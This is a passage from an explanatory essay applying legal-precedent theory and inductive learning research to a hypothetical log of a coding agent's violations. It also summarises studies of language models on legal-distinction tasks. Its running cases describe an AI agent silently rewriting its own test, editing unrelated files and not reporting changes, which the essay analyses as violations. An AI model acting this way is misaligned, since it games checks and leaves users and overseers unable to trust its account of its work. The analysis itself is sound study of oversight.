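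*Mason* also illustrates how precedents fail to combine. In *National Instrument Labs v. Hycel* (1979), the plaintiff had disclosed its information during negotiations, but won because the defendant knew that it was confidential. In *K & G Oil Tool v. G & G Fishing Tool* (1958), a competitor could have worked out the design by examining the product, but the product was unique, and the plaintiff also won. Mason had both weaknesses and both strengths. It seems obvious that he should win too, yet neither precedent binds the court when we compare whole cases, because *National Instrument Labs* did not involve a product that others could copy by examining it, and *K & G* did not involve disclosure in negotiations.

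### Dividing a case into issues

Bench-Capon and Atkinson's remedy is to apply precedents to issues, the separate questions a court must answer to reach its verdict. In trade-secret law, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. To be a trade secret, the information must be valuable, and its owner must have kept it secret. Misappropriation requires either improper means or use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship. Each factor bears on only one or two of these issues.

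When cases are compared issue by issue, a court can use *K & G* to settle whether Mason's recipe was valuable and *National Instrument Labs* to settle whether there was a confidential relationship. Disclosure in negotiations no longer prevents the court from using *K & G*, because disclosure has nothing to do with value. Bench-Capon and Atkinson work through six real cases in an order chosen for illustration. Earlier cases settle one of the later ones under the ordinary reason model and three under the issue-by-issue comparison.

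They also cite a program that predicted the outcomes of trade-secret cases. When it divided cases into issues, it reached a prediction in 99.5% of them, compared with 73.1% for a system that treated each case as a whole. These figures do not measure how often the predictions were right. The *Mason* judgment is better evidence that dividing cases into issues matches legal practice. The court cited three precedents on whether an easily copied recipe could be a trade secret and did not compare the other facts of those cases. The same passage shows how uncertain a reconstructed reason can be, because the court seems to have relied on Mason's security measures, while Bench-Capon and Atkinson's worked example relies on the uniqueness of his product.

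Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, estimates how many precedents this approach would need for trade-secret law. He arranges the law as a tree of small questions, each with at most five inputs. Five yes-or-no inputs have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so at most 32 precedents settle any one question. Many questions need only four or eight, and some precedents settle more than one question. He concludes that fewer than 150 precedents would resolve the whole tree, even under the result model, and that recording reasons would reduce the number substantially. A collection of that size is realistic, since an earlier prediction system used more than 180 cases.

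Some questions hardly need precedents. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2022) gives the example of a plaintiff who has waived confidentiality. He loses on that issue even if the defendant signed a non-disclosure agreement, because a waiver by its nature defeats the agreement.

The estimate of 150 is a minimum that assumes a well-chosen set. A real collection will have many cases on some questions and none on others, because litigants do not choose their disputes to fill gaps in it. More importantly, the tree relies on law that someone had already put into words. Bench-Capon took its upper levels from the *Restatement of Torts*, a written summary of American law, rather than inferring them from bare verdicts. Courts sometimes supply such a structure themselves, as the US Supreme Court did in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), where it set out a three-part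 test for public funding of religious schools.

A company could divide its coding log in the same way, by asking whether the agent was entitled to make the change and whether it told the user. Failing either test would be a violation. F would then be a violation, because permission bears only on the first question. But this assumes permission is irrelevant to reporting, which nothing in the log establishes. Someone who thought permission could excuse silence would list P1 under both questions, and whether F was a violation would again depend on why the reviewer condemned Case C.

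Dividing the questions more finely can also change which cases are bound by precedent. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon discusses models that put layers of intermediate concepts between the basic factors and the outcome. Some cases are bound only when a model uses these layers, and others only when it uses the basic factors alone. He concludes that the intermediate concepts should help explain decisions but not constrain them.

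### Facts that come in degrees

In all these counts, a factor is either present or absent, but the *Restatement* refers to the "extent" to which outsiders know the information and the "ease or difficulty" of copying it. Factors in the coding log also vary by degree. One command would have restored the old test in Case A, but another change might take an afternoon to reverse, and the table has only "yes" or a dash.

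Precedents can fix the threshold. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's example concerns whether someone has moved his home for tax purposes, which depends partly on how long he has been abroad. Suppose a judge treated an absence of 18 months as long enough to count in favour of a move. Under the result model, later judges must treat any absence of at least 18 months as long enough. If the judge's stated reason was that anything over a year is enough, the reason model requires them to treat every absence of more than 12 months that way. Only the reason model therefore settles how to treat an absence of 14 months.

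Horty builds degrees into the ranking of reasons. Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint* that this is an unnecessary complication. They would first decide whether the facts are enough for a factor to apply, and then compare factors. This keeps the ranking simple and lets a reviewer collect separate precedents on what counts as "easily undone". The disadvantage is that the threshold discards differences of degree, so a change that takes one command to reverse and one that takes ten minutes both become P2. Thresholds can also depend on each other. A brief note at the end of a long summary might be an adequate report of a new colour scheme, but not of a rewritten test.

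A careless choice of factors can even stop a precedent from covering a worse case. Suppose a company with a unique product loses because it told outsiders its secret. Another such company then publishes its secret in a public forum. If disclosure to outsiders and public disclosure are separate factors, the reason for the first decision is missing from the second case, so the precedent doesn't apply, although the second company has plainly done more to destroy its secret. Bench-Capon and Atkinson fix this by recording the weaker factor whenever the stronger one is present. If the coding log had a column for lying about a change, the reviewer would likewise need to mark W2 for every lie. Otherwise, a precedent about silence might not cover an agent that lied.

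### Whether precedents can bind without rules

The American legal scholars Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin reject attempts to explain precedent without binding rules. In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2004), they argue that following the rules laid down in earlier cases works better than reasoning from the results of those cases or from principles implicit in them. A later version, *Judges as Rule Makers* (2007), distinguishes the scope of a precedent, meaning the range of decisions it affects, from its force, meaning the conditions under which a bound court may disregard it. They disagree with Horty mainly about scope.

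Suppose a reviewer who must decide Case D thinks Case A was wrongly decided because the change was so easy to undo. On the five factors in the table, D is at least as strong a case for a violation as A, but the verdict in A did not establish that only those five matter. She might point out that the user in D was an experienced programmer who would have noticed the change anyway. If she alone decides whether that difference matters, Case A does not constrain her, whereas the rule "never change your own test silently" would.

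Horty replies that a precedent can exclude particular verdicts even when later courts may modify its rule. He connects the reason model to Raz's view that later courts may narrow a rule only in ways that preserve the old result. Suppose that Case A produced the rule "rewriting your own test is a violation". The reviewer in Case B could add "unless the user has authorised it", because the agent in Case A had no authorisation and the narrower rule still condemns it. The reviewer in Case E could not add "unless the change is easy to undo", because that exception would also have cleared the agent in Case A. The reason model likewise permits ranking {P1} above {W1}, but not {P2} above {W1}, because Case A ranked {W1} above {P2}. Horty proves that the two approaches always permit the same decisions, so a court free to narrow rules in this way is still under a definite constraint.

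This answers the objection that modifiable rules cannot bind anyone, but it assumes that the list of factors is fixed. A reviewer who may add a column for the user's experience can avoid being bound by Case A even in D. Rules do not remove this difficulty, because someone bound by "never change your own test silently" can still argue about what counts as silence or as a change. Rigoni (2014) argues more generally that the objections to reasoning by analogy apply at least as well to theories based on strict rules, which also fail to explain why judges distinguish precedents. Alexander and Sherwin acknowledge that their model seems resistant to change, and propose refinements to make reform easier.

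Horty's reply seems sufficient for a log with an agreed set of columns. D is a violation, and a reviewer who wants to allow it has to overturn Case A. The objection is stronger when each act is described in free text, because almost any detail can then become a new factor. A company that wants its past verdicts to bind later reviewers therefore has to decide who may add a column, and on what grounds.

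## Distinguishing a new case from a past violation

In law, a judge distinguishes a precedent when she declines to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), an English court refused to enforce a husband's promise to his wife because the couple had not intended it to be legally binding. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), another wife sued on her husband's promise and won. The court distinguished *Balfour* because the Merritts had already separated and had put their agreement in writing. Both facts suggest that they meant the promise to be binding, so the reason for the decision in *Balfour* did not apply to them. The two marriages must have differed in many other ways, and a theory of distinguishing has to explain why those differences would not have been enough to distinguish the cases.

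### Narrowing the earlier rule

According to Raz, a court may narrow an earlier rule only if it keeps all the old requirements and adds a new one, and the narrowed rule still justifies the old outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away trust property. A court rules that anyone who receives such property without paying for it must return it. A later recipient also paid nothing, but she used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it by making an exception for recipients who relied on the gift to their disadvantage. The first recipient had not relied on it, so he would still lose under the narrower rule.

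Similarly, a reviewer could allow the silent but authorised rewriting in Case F by adding "unless the user has authorised the change" to the rule from Case A, as long as silence alone was not the reason for the decision in Case C.

Horty proved that narrowing rules is equivalent to keeping the ranking of reasons consistent, and a single precedent is enough to show why. For example, a reviewer might allow a new act because of a set of excuses, Q, even though the old rule covers the act.

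- If she is narrowing a rule, she adds the exception "unless Q". The old outcome survives exactly when the old case did not contain all of Q.
- If she is ranking reasons, she places Q above the reason for the old decision. She contradicts the old case exactly when it did contain all of Q, because that case ranked its reason above every excuse present.

Both methods therefore exclude excuses that have already failed. When several old rules cover the new act, she repeats the check for each rule.

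A reviewer who distinguishes a new case from a precedent also binds later reviewers. If we read the log cautiously, so that the reasons include every factor that favoured finding a violation, it settles 11 of the 32 possible combinations of factors. Allowing F because the user gave permission raises that number to 15, since later reviewers must then also allow silent but authorised changes that stay within the task.

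### When the new case lacks something

In Case E, the agent rewrote its test without permission but reported the change, which was easy to undo. If Case A was wrong because the agent both rewrote the test and kept silent about it, the rule doesn't cover Case E, so there is nothing to distinguish. Similarly, in *Read v Lyons* (1947), a munitions worker injured by an explosion inside a factory could not rely on the strict liability rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* because nothing had escaped from the land.

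E is harder if the rewriting alone was the reason for the verdict in Case A. The reviewer still can't make an exception for changes that are easy to undo, but she might note that only the agent in Case A kept quiet, and restate the rule as "an agent may not rewrite its own test *and keep quiet about it*". This rule keeps the old condition, adds another, and still justifies the verdict in Case A, so it seems to satisfy both of Raz's conditions. Yet the reason model requires her to find a violation in E.

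The two approaches give different results here because Horty's equivalence concerns exceptions based on a fact in the agent's favour. The reviewer in E has added a condition to her colleague's reason rather than found a new excuse. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation and argues that it is not a kind of distinguishing. Distinguishing adds to the ranking of reasons, whereas restrictive reinterpretation removes part of it. If the reason in Case A was the rewriting alone and the reason in Case C was the silence and the out-of-scope edit together, the log settles 15 combinations. Adding silence to the reason in Case A reduces this to 11, reopening the four combinations in which an agent rewrites its test without permission but reports it.

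If reviewers may do this to every past case, each reason will eventually include every factor that favoured the verdict. Mullins proves that the reason model then gives the same answers as the result model, so the reasons that earlier reviewers recorded no longer constrain anyone.

Courts do reinterpret precedents in this way. Under the former English doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. Rupert Cross and J. W. Harris, who wrote a standard English book on precedent, follow Raz in treating distinguishing and restrictive reinterpretation as uses of one power to restrict a precedent's scope. Horty regards restrictive reinterpretation as overruling in disguise. Mullins takes an intermediate position and calls the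 practice constrained overruling, because the outcome and facts of the old case still stand.

It makes sense to let any reviewer allow F, because that decision relies on a fact the reviewer in Case A never had to consider. Allowing E by adding to the reason given in Case A sets aside something that reviewer did decide, so it makes sense to reserve that power for someone who could also overturn the verdict.

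Later cases can make a reason harder to reinterpret. Suppose another agent rewrites its test and reports this, but also edits an unrelated file, and the changes are easy to undo. The reviewer again records a violation "because the agent rewrote its own test". Someone could add the agent's silence to the reason in Case A, but the second agent reported its rewrite. They could add the unrelated edit to the reason in the new case, but Case A involved no such edit. No reason with an added condition fits both cases. Mullins sketches a rule that would require courts to reinterpret such related cases together, although he is inclined to treat it as a demand for coherence rather than a strict limit.

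Another solution is to give the log a new column, P3, for changes that the agent reported. E would then contain an excuse that was missing from Case A, and the reviewer could distinguish Case A in the ordinary way. Mullins accepts that this works in simple examples but raises two difficulties. A record that omits a fact may be incomplete, so we can't always infer that the fact was absent. And the absence of a fact that would help one side does not always help the other. For example, a competitor doesn't gain an argument by having bribed nobody. In the coding log, a dash means that the factor was absent, which resolves the first difficulty if reviewers check every column. They would have to settle the second difficulty separately for each factor. Reporting a change seems to count in an agent's favour, while leaving unrelated files alone is only what the user expected.

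### Why a trivial difference is not enough

Raz's two conditions do not exclude silly distinctions. If the agent in Case A rewrote its test on a Monday, the exception "unless it was a Tuesday" would leave the old verdict intact. Raz suggests that a court may make only the changes the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer proposes a presumption against distinguishing. Either restriction would help, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that judges are not bound by either. They often distinguish cases without asking what the earlier court would have thought, and they do not usually start with a presumption against doing so.

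The encyclopedia gives a better answer, which follows from Lamond's view that a later court must treat the precedent as correctly decided. A difference justifies a new outcome only if it strengthens the case against the old one. Suppose the first trust case concerned jewellery and the second concerns land. A judge who dislikes the first decision cannot use that difference unless land raises a special consideration about who should keep the property. Otherwise, ruling differently implies that the first decision was wrong, which she has no power to say. The Tuesday exception fails for the same reason.

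This test is less helpful with differences that matter only a little. If the user in Case D was an experienced programmer, for example, that is some reason to be lenient. But the verdict in Case A shows that the reasons for finding a violation outweighed the ease of undoing the change, not by how much, so the reviewer can't tell whether a small additional excuse should alter the result. Larry Alexander doubts that courts can generally make such comparisons. The test therefore rules out irrelevant differences but leaves weak ones to the reviewer's judgment, unless the company has fixed the list of factors in advance.

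### Arguing over a difference in three moves

Researchers in AI and law began with how lawyers argue about a difference, and only later modelled when it frees a court from a precedent. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s with Edwina Rissland, constructs arguments about trade-secret disputes in three moves. Case F shows how they work:

1. One side cites a past case that has the outcome it wants and shares some facts with the new one. Someone who wants a violation in F cites Case A, where the agent also rewrote its test silently.
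2. The other side distinguishes that case, cites a counterexample, or does both. The agent's defender points out that nobody had authorised the change in Case A, and cites Case B, where the reviewer allowed an authorised change.
3. The first side rebuts the reply. It distinguishes Case B, because the agent there reported what it had done, and adds that permission did not save the silent agent in Case C.

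The argument ends without a verdict, which is appropriate for F, since the log leaves it open on some readings.

A difference between a new case and an old one counts as a distinction only if it weakens the comparison. Either the old case had a fact that helped the winning side and the new case lacks it, or the new case has a fact that favors the side that lost and the old case lacked it. The change in Case A was easy to undo and the change in Case F was not, but this difference doesn't help the agent's defender because it makes F worse. Case D differs from Case A only in having an additional fault, so the defender has no distinction to draw.

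### Emphasising and downplaying a difference

HYPO can list distinctions, but lawyers also argue about how much each one matters. CATO, which Vincent Aleven built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases, has a hierarchy for making such arguments. In it, factors support or oppose broader concerns, such as whether a company tried to keep its information secret, and these concerns bear on legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret.

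Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turn CATO's approach into exact rules. Each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path from a factor to a concern is strong only if all its links are strong. A factor on a weak path loses its effect when an opposing factor in the same case has a strong path to the same concern. The researchers call this blocking, and any support that isn't blocked is effective support.

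Suppose a fact that helped the winning side in the old case is missing from the new one. An advocate can downplay the difference if another fact in the new case gives that same side effective support on the same concern. Her opponent can emphasise the difference if no fact in the new case does so. When the difference is an additional fact in the new case, they look for the substitute in the old case instead. A fact can bear on several concerns, so advocates may be able to emphasise a difference on one concern and downplay it on another. A distinction is significant if someone can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

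Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that lost a trade-secret case because it had taken no security measures. A second company has also taken none and has waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but the former employee it is suing knew that the information was confidential. The waiver is not a distinction, because it makes the second company's position worse. The employee's knowledge is a distinction that helps the second company on the issue of whether he had notice of confidentiality. Nothing in the first case helped the first company on that issue, so the distinction is significant and gives the second company a good argument for a different result.

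To apply these rules to the coding log, we need a small hierarchy of facts and the issues they bear on. Suppose silence bears on whether the agent told the user, while rewriting a test, editing an unrelated file and having permission bear on whether it was entitled to make the change. In Case E, unlike Case A, the agent was not silent. Nothing else in E suggests that the user was left uninformed, so the distinction is significant.

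F differs from Case C in that the agent did not edit an unrelated file. It did rewrite its own test, and if that is strong evidence that an agent exceeded its authority, the critic can downplay the difference. Both agents interfered with something they should have left alone, so Case C remains a good comparison. If rewriting a test is only weak evidence of this, and permission is strong evidence against it, the permission in F prevents the rewriting from substituting for the unrelated edit, and the distinction becomes significant. The persuasiveness of Case C therefore depends largely on the strength someone assigned to the link between rewriting a test and exceeding authority.

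A significant distinction under CATO's rules is a strong argument for treating the cases differently, but it doesn't determine whether the reviewer is free to depart from the precedent. If the reviewer in Case A relied on the rewriting alone, the reason model still requires a finding of violation in E, however easy it is to emphasise the agent's honesty.

### Testing language models on significant distinctions

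Zhang and colleagues used these rules to test six configurations of language models from 2025. They generated pairs of trade-secret cases with four factors per case, and used a conventional program to compute the correct answers. Each task had 253 problems. The models received the cases as lists of factors, along with the definitions and a worked example, so they did not have to interpret a judgment or know any law. For the harder tasks, they received CATO's hierarchy as a diagram as well.

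In the easiest task, the models only had to list the distinctions, and all six answered every problem correctly. The next task was to assess the role of one distinction, and the last was to find every significant distinction between the two cases.

| Model | Assessing one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% |
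| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30.04% | 0.00% |

Part of the drop in the last column comes from the scoring. A model received no credit for a problem if it misjudged even one distinction. The problem the researchers discuss in most detail had four distinctions. A model that judged each one correctly 78.66% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right in about 38% of problems. The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 34%, so strict scoring could explain most of its decline. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 72%, far above the 23% it achieved. These are rough estimates, because the number of distinctions varies between problems, but they suggest that GPT-5 had particular difficulty keeping track of several comparisons at once.

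The scores for assessing one distinction are also hard to compare with random guessing. The paper describes the answer as two judgments, whether the distinction can be emphasised and whether it can be downplayed, but the printed prompt contains only one question, whether the distinction is significant. Random guessing on a single yes-or-no question would be right half the time, well above the 30% that Qwen3 scored without reasoning.

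In one problem, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly judged a distinction significant because the two companies' products were identical in the new case but not in the old one. It overlooked the defendant's use of invasive techniques in the old case, which supported the same broader issue and made the difference easy to downplay. Qwen3 reasoned at much greater length, repeating the definitions several times, and applied the rules more accurately.

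The paper's title refers to its finding that models used more reasoning on the problems they got wrong. When assessing a single distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or pieces of words) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The pattern is less consistent than the researchers suggest, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. It also doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, because difficult problems would lead to both longer reasoning and more errors even if the extra reasoning always helped. The two versions of Qwen3 are better evidence. Reasoning raised Qwen3's score on the hardest task from zero to 34%, the best result of any model, and Qwen3 also used the most tokens.

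Much stronger models are now available, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the experiment shows that a conventional program can do the whole comparison without error once someone has supplied the factors and the hierarchy. A company that keeps a log like ours would do better to use such a program for the comparison and a language model to read each incident description and decide which factors it contains, which the program can't do.

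Other researchers have had models write the arguments. Zhang and colleagues cite several such studies, including one that automatically tests whether three-move arguments are faithful to the cases and whether models abstain. Abstaining matters because an honest advocate has nothing to cite when two cases share no factors.

### Whether models represent factors internally

A company that relies on a model to identify factors will want to know whether the model has picked up the legally important fact or only familiar wording. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for CATO's 26 factors in the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of three small open models. They had language models generate and label 6,992 short passages that each illustrated a factor, and 901 that contained none. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels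 on 217.

The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect each factor from the activations. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every passage with the factor ranks above every passage without it. The probes scored at least 0.998 for all 26 factors in all three models.

A classifier that used only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage was also nearly perfect, so the passages were easy to tell apart by their vocabulary. The probes therefore show that the activations contain information about the factors, but not that the models represent anything beyond the wording. They also do not show that a model uses this information when it compares two cases.

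Zhang and Ashley also tried to locate each factor more precisely. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At the middle layer they sampled, the best single feature for each factor had an average AUC of about 0.95, and the best five together reached almost 0.99. Five features chosen at random scored between 0.53 and 0.58, so the information is concentrated in a few features.

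Some of those features do not separate factors that lawyers treat as different. CATO has one factor for information that a competitor could have obtained by taking a product apart, and another for information that the defendant did obtain that way. The difference matters because a competitor who could have worked out a secret honestly may still have stolen it. In the smallest Qwen model, the same feature is the best single indicator of both factors. In the other two models, one feature covers both information available from public sources and information that the company itself disclosed in a public forum. An expert would want to check pairs like these before trusting such a feature to identify factors.

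## Generalising when almost every example is a violation

A reviewer can clear a new act by precedent only if the record contains a comparable act that someone has already cleared. In the coding agent's log, that act is in Case B, where the agent replaced an outdated test with the user's permission and said so. If the company had logged only violations, the log would hold just Cases A and C. Under the reason model, a precedent can require only its own verdict, so nothing in that log could require a reviewer to allow a new act, however harmless.

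On the cautious reading, Cases A and C settle seven of the 32 combinations of factors, and with the shortest possible reasons they settle 14. All the settled combinations are violations, and the rest are undecided. Even an authorised, easily reversed change with no fault, which Case B required the reviewer to allow, is now undecided.

Two absurd rules fit the shortened log. One forbids everything, and the other forbids only the exact acts in Cases A and C. We can exclude the second by assuming, as before, that an extra fault never excuses an act, because Case D must then be a violation too. But the first rule, which forbids all 32 combinations, also satisfies that assumption. Logging more violations won't help, because a violation excludes only rules that permit it, so it can never show that a rule is too broad.

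### What Gold proved about one-sided examples

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold showed how serious this asymmetry can be. He was studying how anyone could learn a language from correct sentences alone, but his proof applies to any set that a learner must infer only from examples of its members, including the set of forbidden acts.

Gold's learner sees an endless series of examples, which here are violations, and guesses the whole prohibition after each one. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right answer and never changes it again, even if it never knows that it has succeeded. The learner has unlimited computing power, sees every forbidden act sooner or later, and is never given a mistaken verdict. But it must use one method that works for every prohibition on a list of candidates, whatever order the violations come in. Gold proved that no method can do this if the list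 includes every prohibition that covers finitely many acts and at least one that covers infinitely many.

To see why, suppose a test can be changed in infinitely many ways, and the candidate rules are a ban on every change and all the bans on finite sets of changes. Suppose also that the learner can identify any of the finite bans from examples. If we show it the same violation over and over, it must eventually guess that only this act is forbidden. We then repeat a second violation until it guesses that exactly those two acts are forbidden, then a third, and so on through every possible change. The learner keeps changing its guess forever, so it never settles on the ban on every change, although that is the only candidate that covers the whole series.

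Including examples of allowed acts removes the difficulty. If the series eventually includes every possible act, with the right verdict on each, the learner can go through a numbered list of candidate rules and always guess the first one that fits the verdicts so far. Every wrong rule listed before the right one eventually conflicts with a verdict, so the learner eventually settles on the right rule.

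Gold's theorem does not strictly apply to a log with five yes-or-no factors, because these give only 32 combinations and every possible prohibition is therefore finite. A reviewer who always guessed the smallest prohibition that fits the examples would eventually be right, but would wrongly clear many forbidden acts before then. With free text, the number of possible descriptions is unlimited. The theorem also requires the learner to cope with any order of examples, including one that an adversary has arranged to mislead it. A learner who knows something about how examples get into the record may do better.

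### The size principle

Bayesian theories of learning usually assume that the examples are a random sample from the set the learner is trying to identify. If a rule h covers |h| kinds of act, each equally likely to appear, the probability of a particular series of n violations is

1 / |h|ⁿ

as long as all of them fall under the rule, and zero if any does not. Smaller rules therefore make the same evidence more probable, and their advantage grows with each example. Psychologists call this the size principle.

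*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates suspicious coincidences with the number game, in which a computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. If it produces 2, 16 and 4, the rule could be "even numbers", of which there are 50, or "powers of two", of which there are seven. That series is (50/7)³, or about 364, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three numbers were powers of two.

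We can do the same with prohibitions. Suppose a narrow rule against changing tests without permission covers 10 kinds of act, and a broad rule against changing anything without permission covers 40. The record contains five violations, all changes to tests. This record is (1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/40)⁵ = 4⁵ = 1,024 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one.

To apply Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies this figure by the odds she would have given before seeing the record. If she had thought the broad rule 100 times as likely, perhaps because most companies have one like it, the narrow rule would still be about 10 times as likely. A single cleared act can be stronger evidence. If a colleague allows an unauthorised change to a colour scheme, the broad rule is wrong, however likely it seemed beforehand, unless the colleague made a mistake.

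Even without any allowed cases, the size principle gives us a reason to reject "everything is forbidden", but Cases A and C provide very little evidence. "Silence is a violation" covers 16 of the 32 combinations, so the two cases favour it over a ban on everything by only 2² = 4 to 1, even if we treat all combinations as equally common. With ten silent violations in the log, the ratio would be 1,024 to 1.

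The opposite absurdity, a rule that forbids only the violations already seen, is harder to exclude. If the five violations in the previous example were all of different kinds, a rule that forbids exactly those five would make them (10/5)⁵ = 32 times as probable as the narrow rule does. The size principle therefore favours a bare list of past violations unless the reviewer already considers such lists unlikely as rules. Researchers who use the number game usually avoid this problem by considering only natural categories. Padmanabhan and colleagues use 33, including primes and multiples of five. A reviewer has no such agreed list, so she has to draw on what she knows about the purposes of rules.

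### How violations get into the record

This arithmetic assumes that recorded violations are a random sample of what is forbidden. Suppose the company audits only changes to tests. Every recorded violation will then involve a test, whether or not other unauthorised changes are forbidden. The record is equally probable under the narrow and broad rules, so the ratio stays at 1 to 1 however many violations the auditors find.

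People seem to take this difference into account. In *Sample selection and inductive generalization*, Lawson and Kalish ran two experiments with 126 adults. Some participants saw individuals selected for having a particular property and learned which category they belonged to. Others saw individuals selected for their category and learned that they had the property. The first group generalised the property very narrowly, and the second much more widely. A log that starts from complaints about misconduct resembles selection for the property, and an audit of test changes resembles selection for the category. The same list of violations can therefore justify a narrow rule in one company and leave the rule's scope open in another.

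Most incident records fall somewhere between a random sample and a complete restriction to one kind of act, because some violations are easier to notice than others. Suppose the broad rule is true, but reviewers are ten times as likely to notice each of the 10 kinds of test change as each of the other 30 kinds of violation. About 77% of recorded violations will then involve tests (100 out of every 130), and five in a row will do so 27% of the time. The five violations now favour the narrow rule by less than 4 to 1, instead of 1,024 to 1.

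The coding log is likely to have a bias of this kind, since a human examines a job only when something looks odd. A job with a well-hidden change does not look odd, so the log will mostly contain badly hidden changes. The Federal Trade Commission's complaints have a similar bias because they leave out close cases. A reader who treated either record as a random sample would conclude that subtle violations were probably allowed.

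Repeated incidents can also exaggerate the evidence. If five users report the same faulty agent for the same change, the record contains five entries but little more information than one. The evidence for the narrow rule is then closer to 4 to 1. A company can reduce these errors by noting why someone examined each job and grouping reports with a common cause.

### Experiments on how widely people read a rule

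Children learn much of morality from one-sided evidence, because adults say "no!" or "don't!" far more often than they explain where a rule stops. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that the size principle could explain some of the distinctions people still learn to draw.

One is the distinction between doing something and allowing it to happen. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the argument using promises. A rule could forbid you only to break your own promises, or it could also require you to stop other people breaking theirs. The first rule is narrower, because your own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises. If adults correct a child only for breaking her own promises, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

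In the 2016 experiments, participants who saw a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, inferred that the rule forbade causing it but not merely allowing it. One example is not much evidence under the size principle, so participants probably already expected rules to be narrow in this way. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people acquire this expectation from the other rules they know, most of which forbid only actions. They tested this in three studies:

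- Participants first learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules that also forbade allowing it. Those who had learned the wider rules were more likely to think that a new rule was wide.
- Learning three wide rules had a stronger effect than learning one.
- Participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

How broadly people generalise from one violation therefore depends partly on rules about different matters. Suppose our coding agent notices that another program has silently rewritten a test but doesn't report it. Most people would probably not think Case A covers this, because the agent did not rewrite the test. They might think it does if the company's other rules held agents responsible for problems they noticed and ignored.

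May objects that wide moral rules are more common than this emphasis on narrow ones suggests. People often wrong each other without intending harm, for example by leaving debts unpaid or dishes unwashed, or by forgetting birthdays. Nichols can reply that learners infer a wide rule when they see violations that only a wide rule explains. That is a good answer when the record contains such violations, but incident records may well leave out omissions, which are often harder to notice than actions.

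Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly by changing how many people a rule might cover. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon (or, in another round, a hat). A video then identified four ribbon-wearers from one group as breaking a rule. Participants, who were never told that anyone's ribbon was acceptable, had to decide who else was breaking it.

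The share of islanders who belonged to the violators' group varied between participants. The table gives the proportion of judgments that applied the rule to other ribbon-wearers.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Same group | Other group | A visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 92% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 83% | 71% | 72% |

The smaller the violators' group, the less willing participants were to extend the rule beyond it, as the size principle predicts. Participants also had to put the rule into words. Among the answers that stated a rule, 30% gave one for everybody when the violators came from the smallest group, compared with 78% when the island had only one group.

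However, the effect was much weaker than the formula implies. If four random violators all come from a group that makes up a fifth of the island, the sample favours a rule for that group alone by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. An unbiased learner would hardly ever apply the rule to the other group, but participants did so 28% of the time. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may be biased toward inclusive rules. Alternatively, some participants may have doubted that the video showed a random sample, in which case they were right to be cautious.

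The researchers repeated the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. The seven- and eight-year-olds also inferred narrower rules when the violators came from the small group, but the five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone in both conditions.

Participants in these experiments could see the whole island, including the ribbon-wearers the video did not pick out, but a reviewer with a log of violations can't see how many similar acts were not flagged. If agents changed 20 tests and 2,000 other files last month, five violations that all involve tests are unlikely to be a coincidence. But if they changed almost nothing but tests, we would expect the same five violations under either rule. A company can count how often agents do each kind of thing, even if nobody has time to judge every instance.

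### Tests of language models

Padmanabhan and colleagues gave the number game to five language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. They also made a version with cities, where a set such as Frankfurt and Marseille could come from "European cities" or "cities in the northern hemisphere". Every example belonged to the hidden category, as in an incident log.

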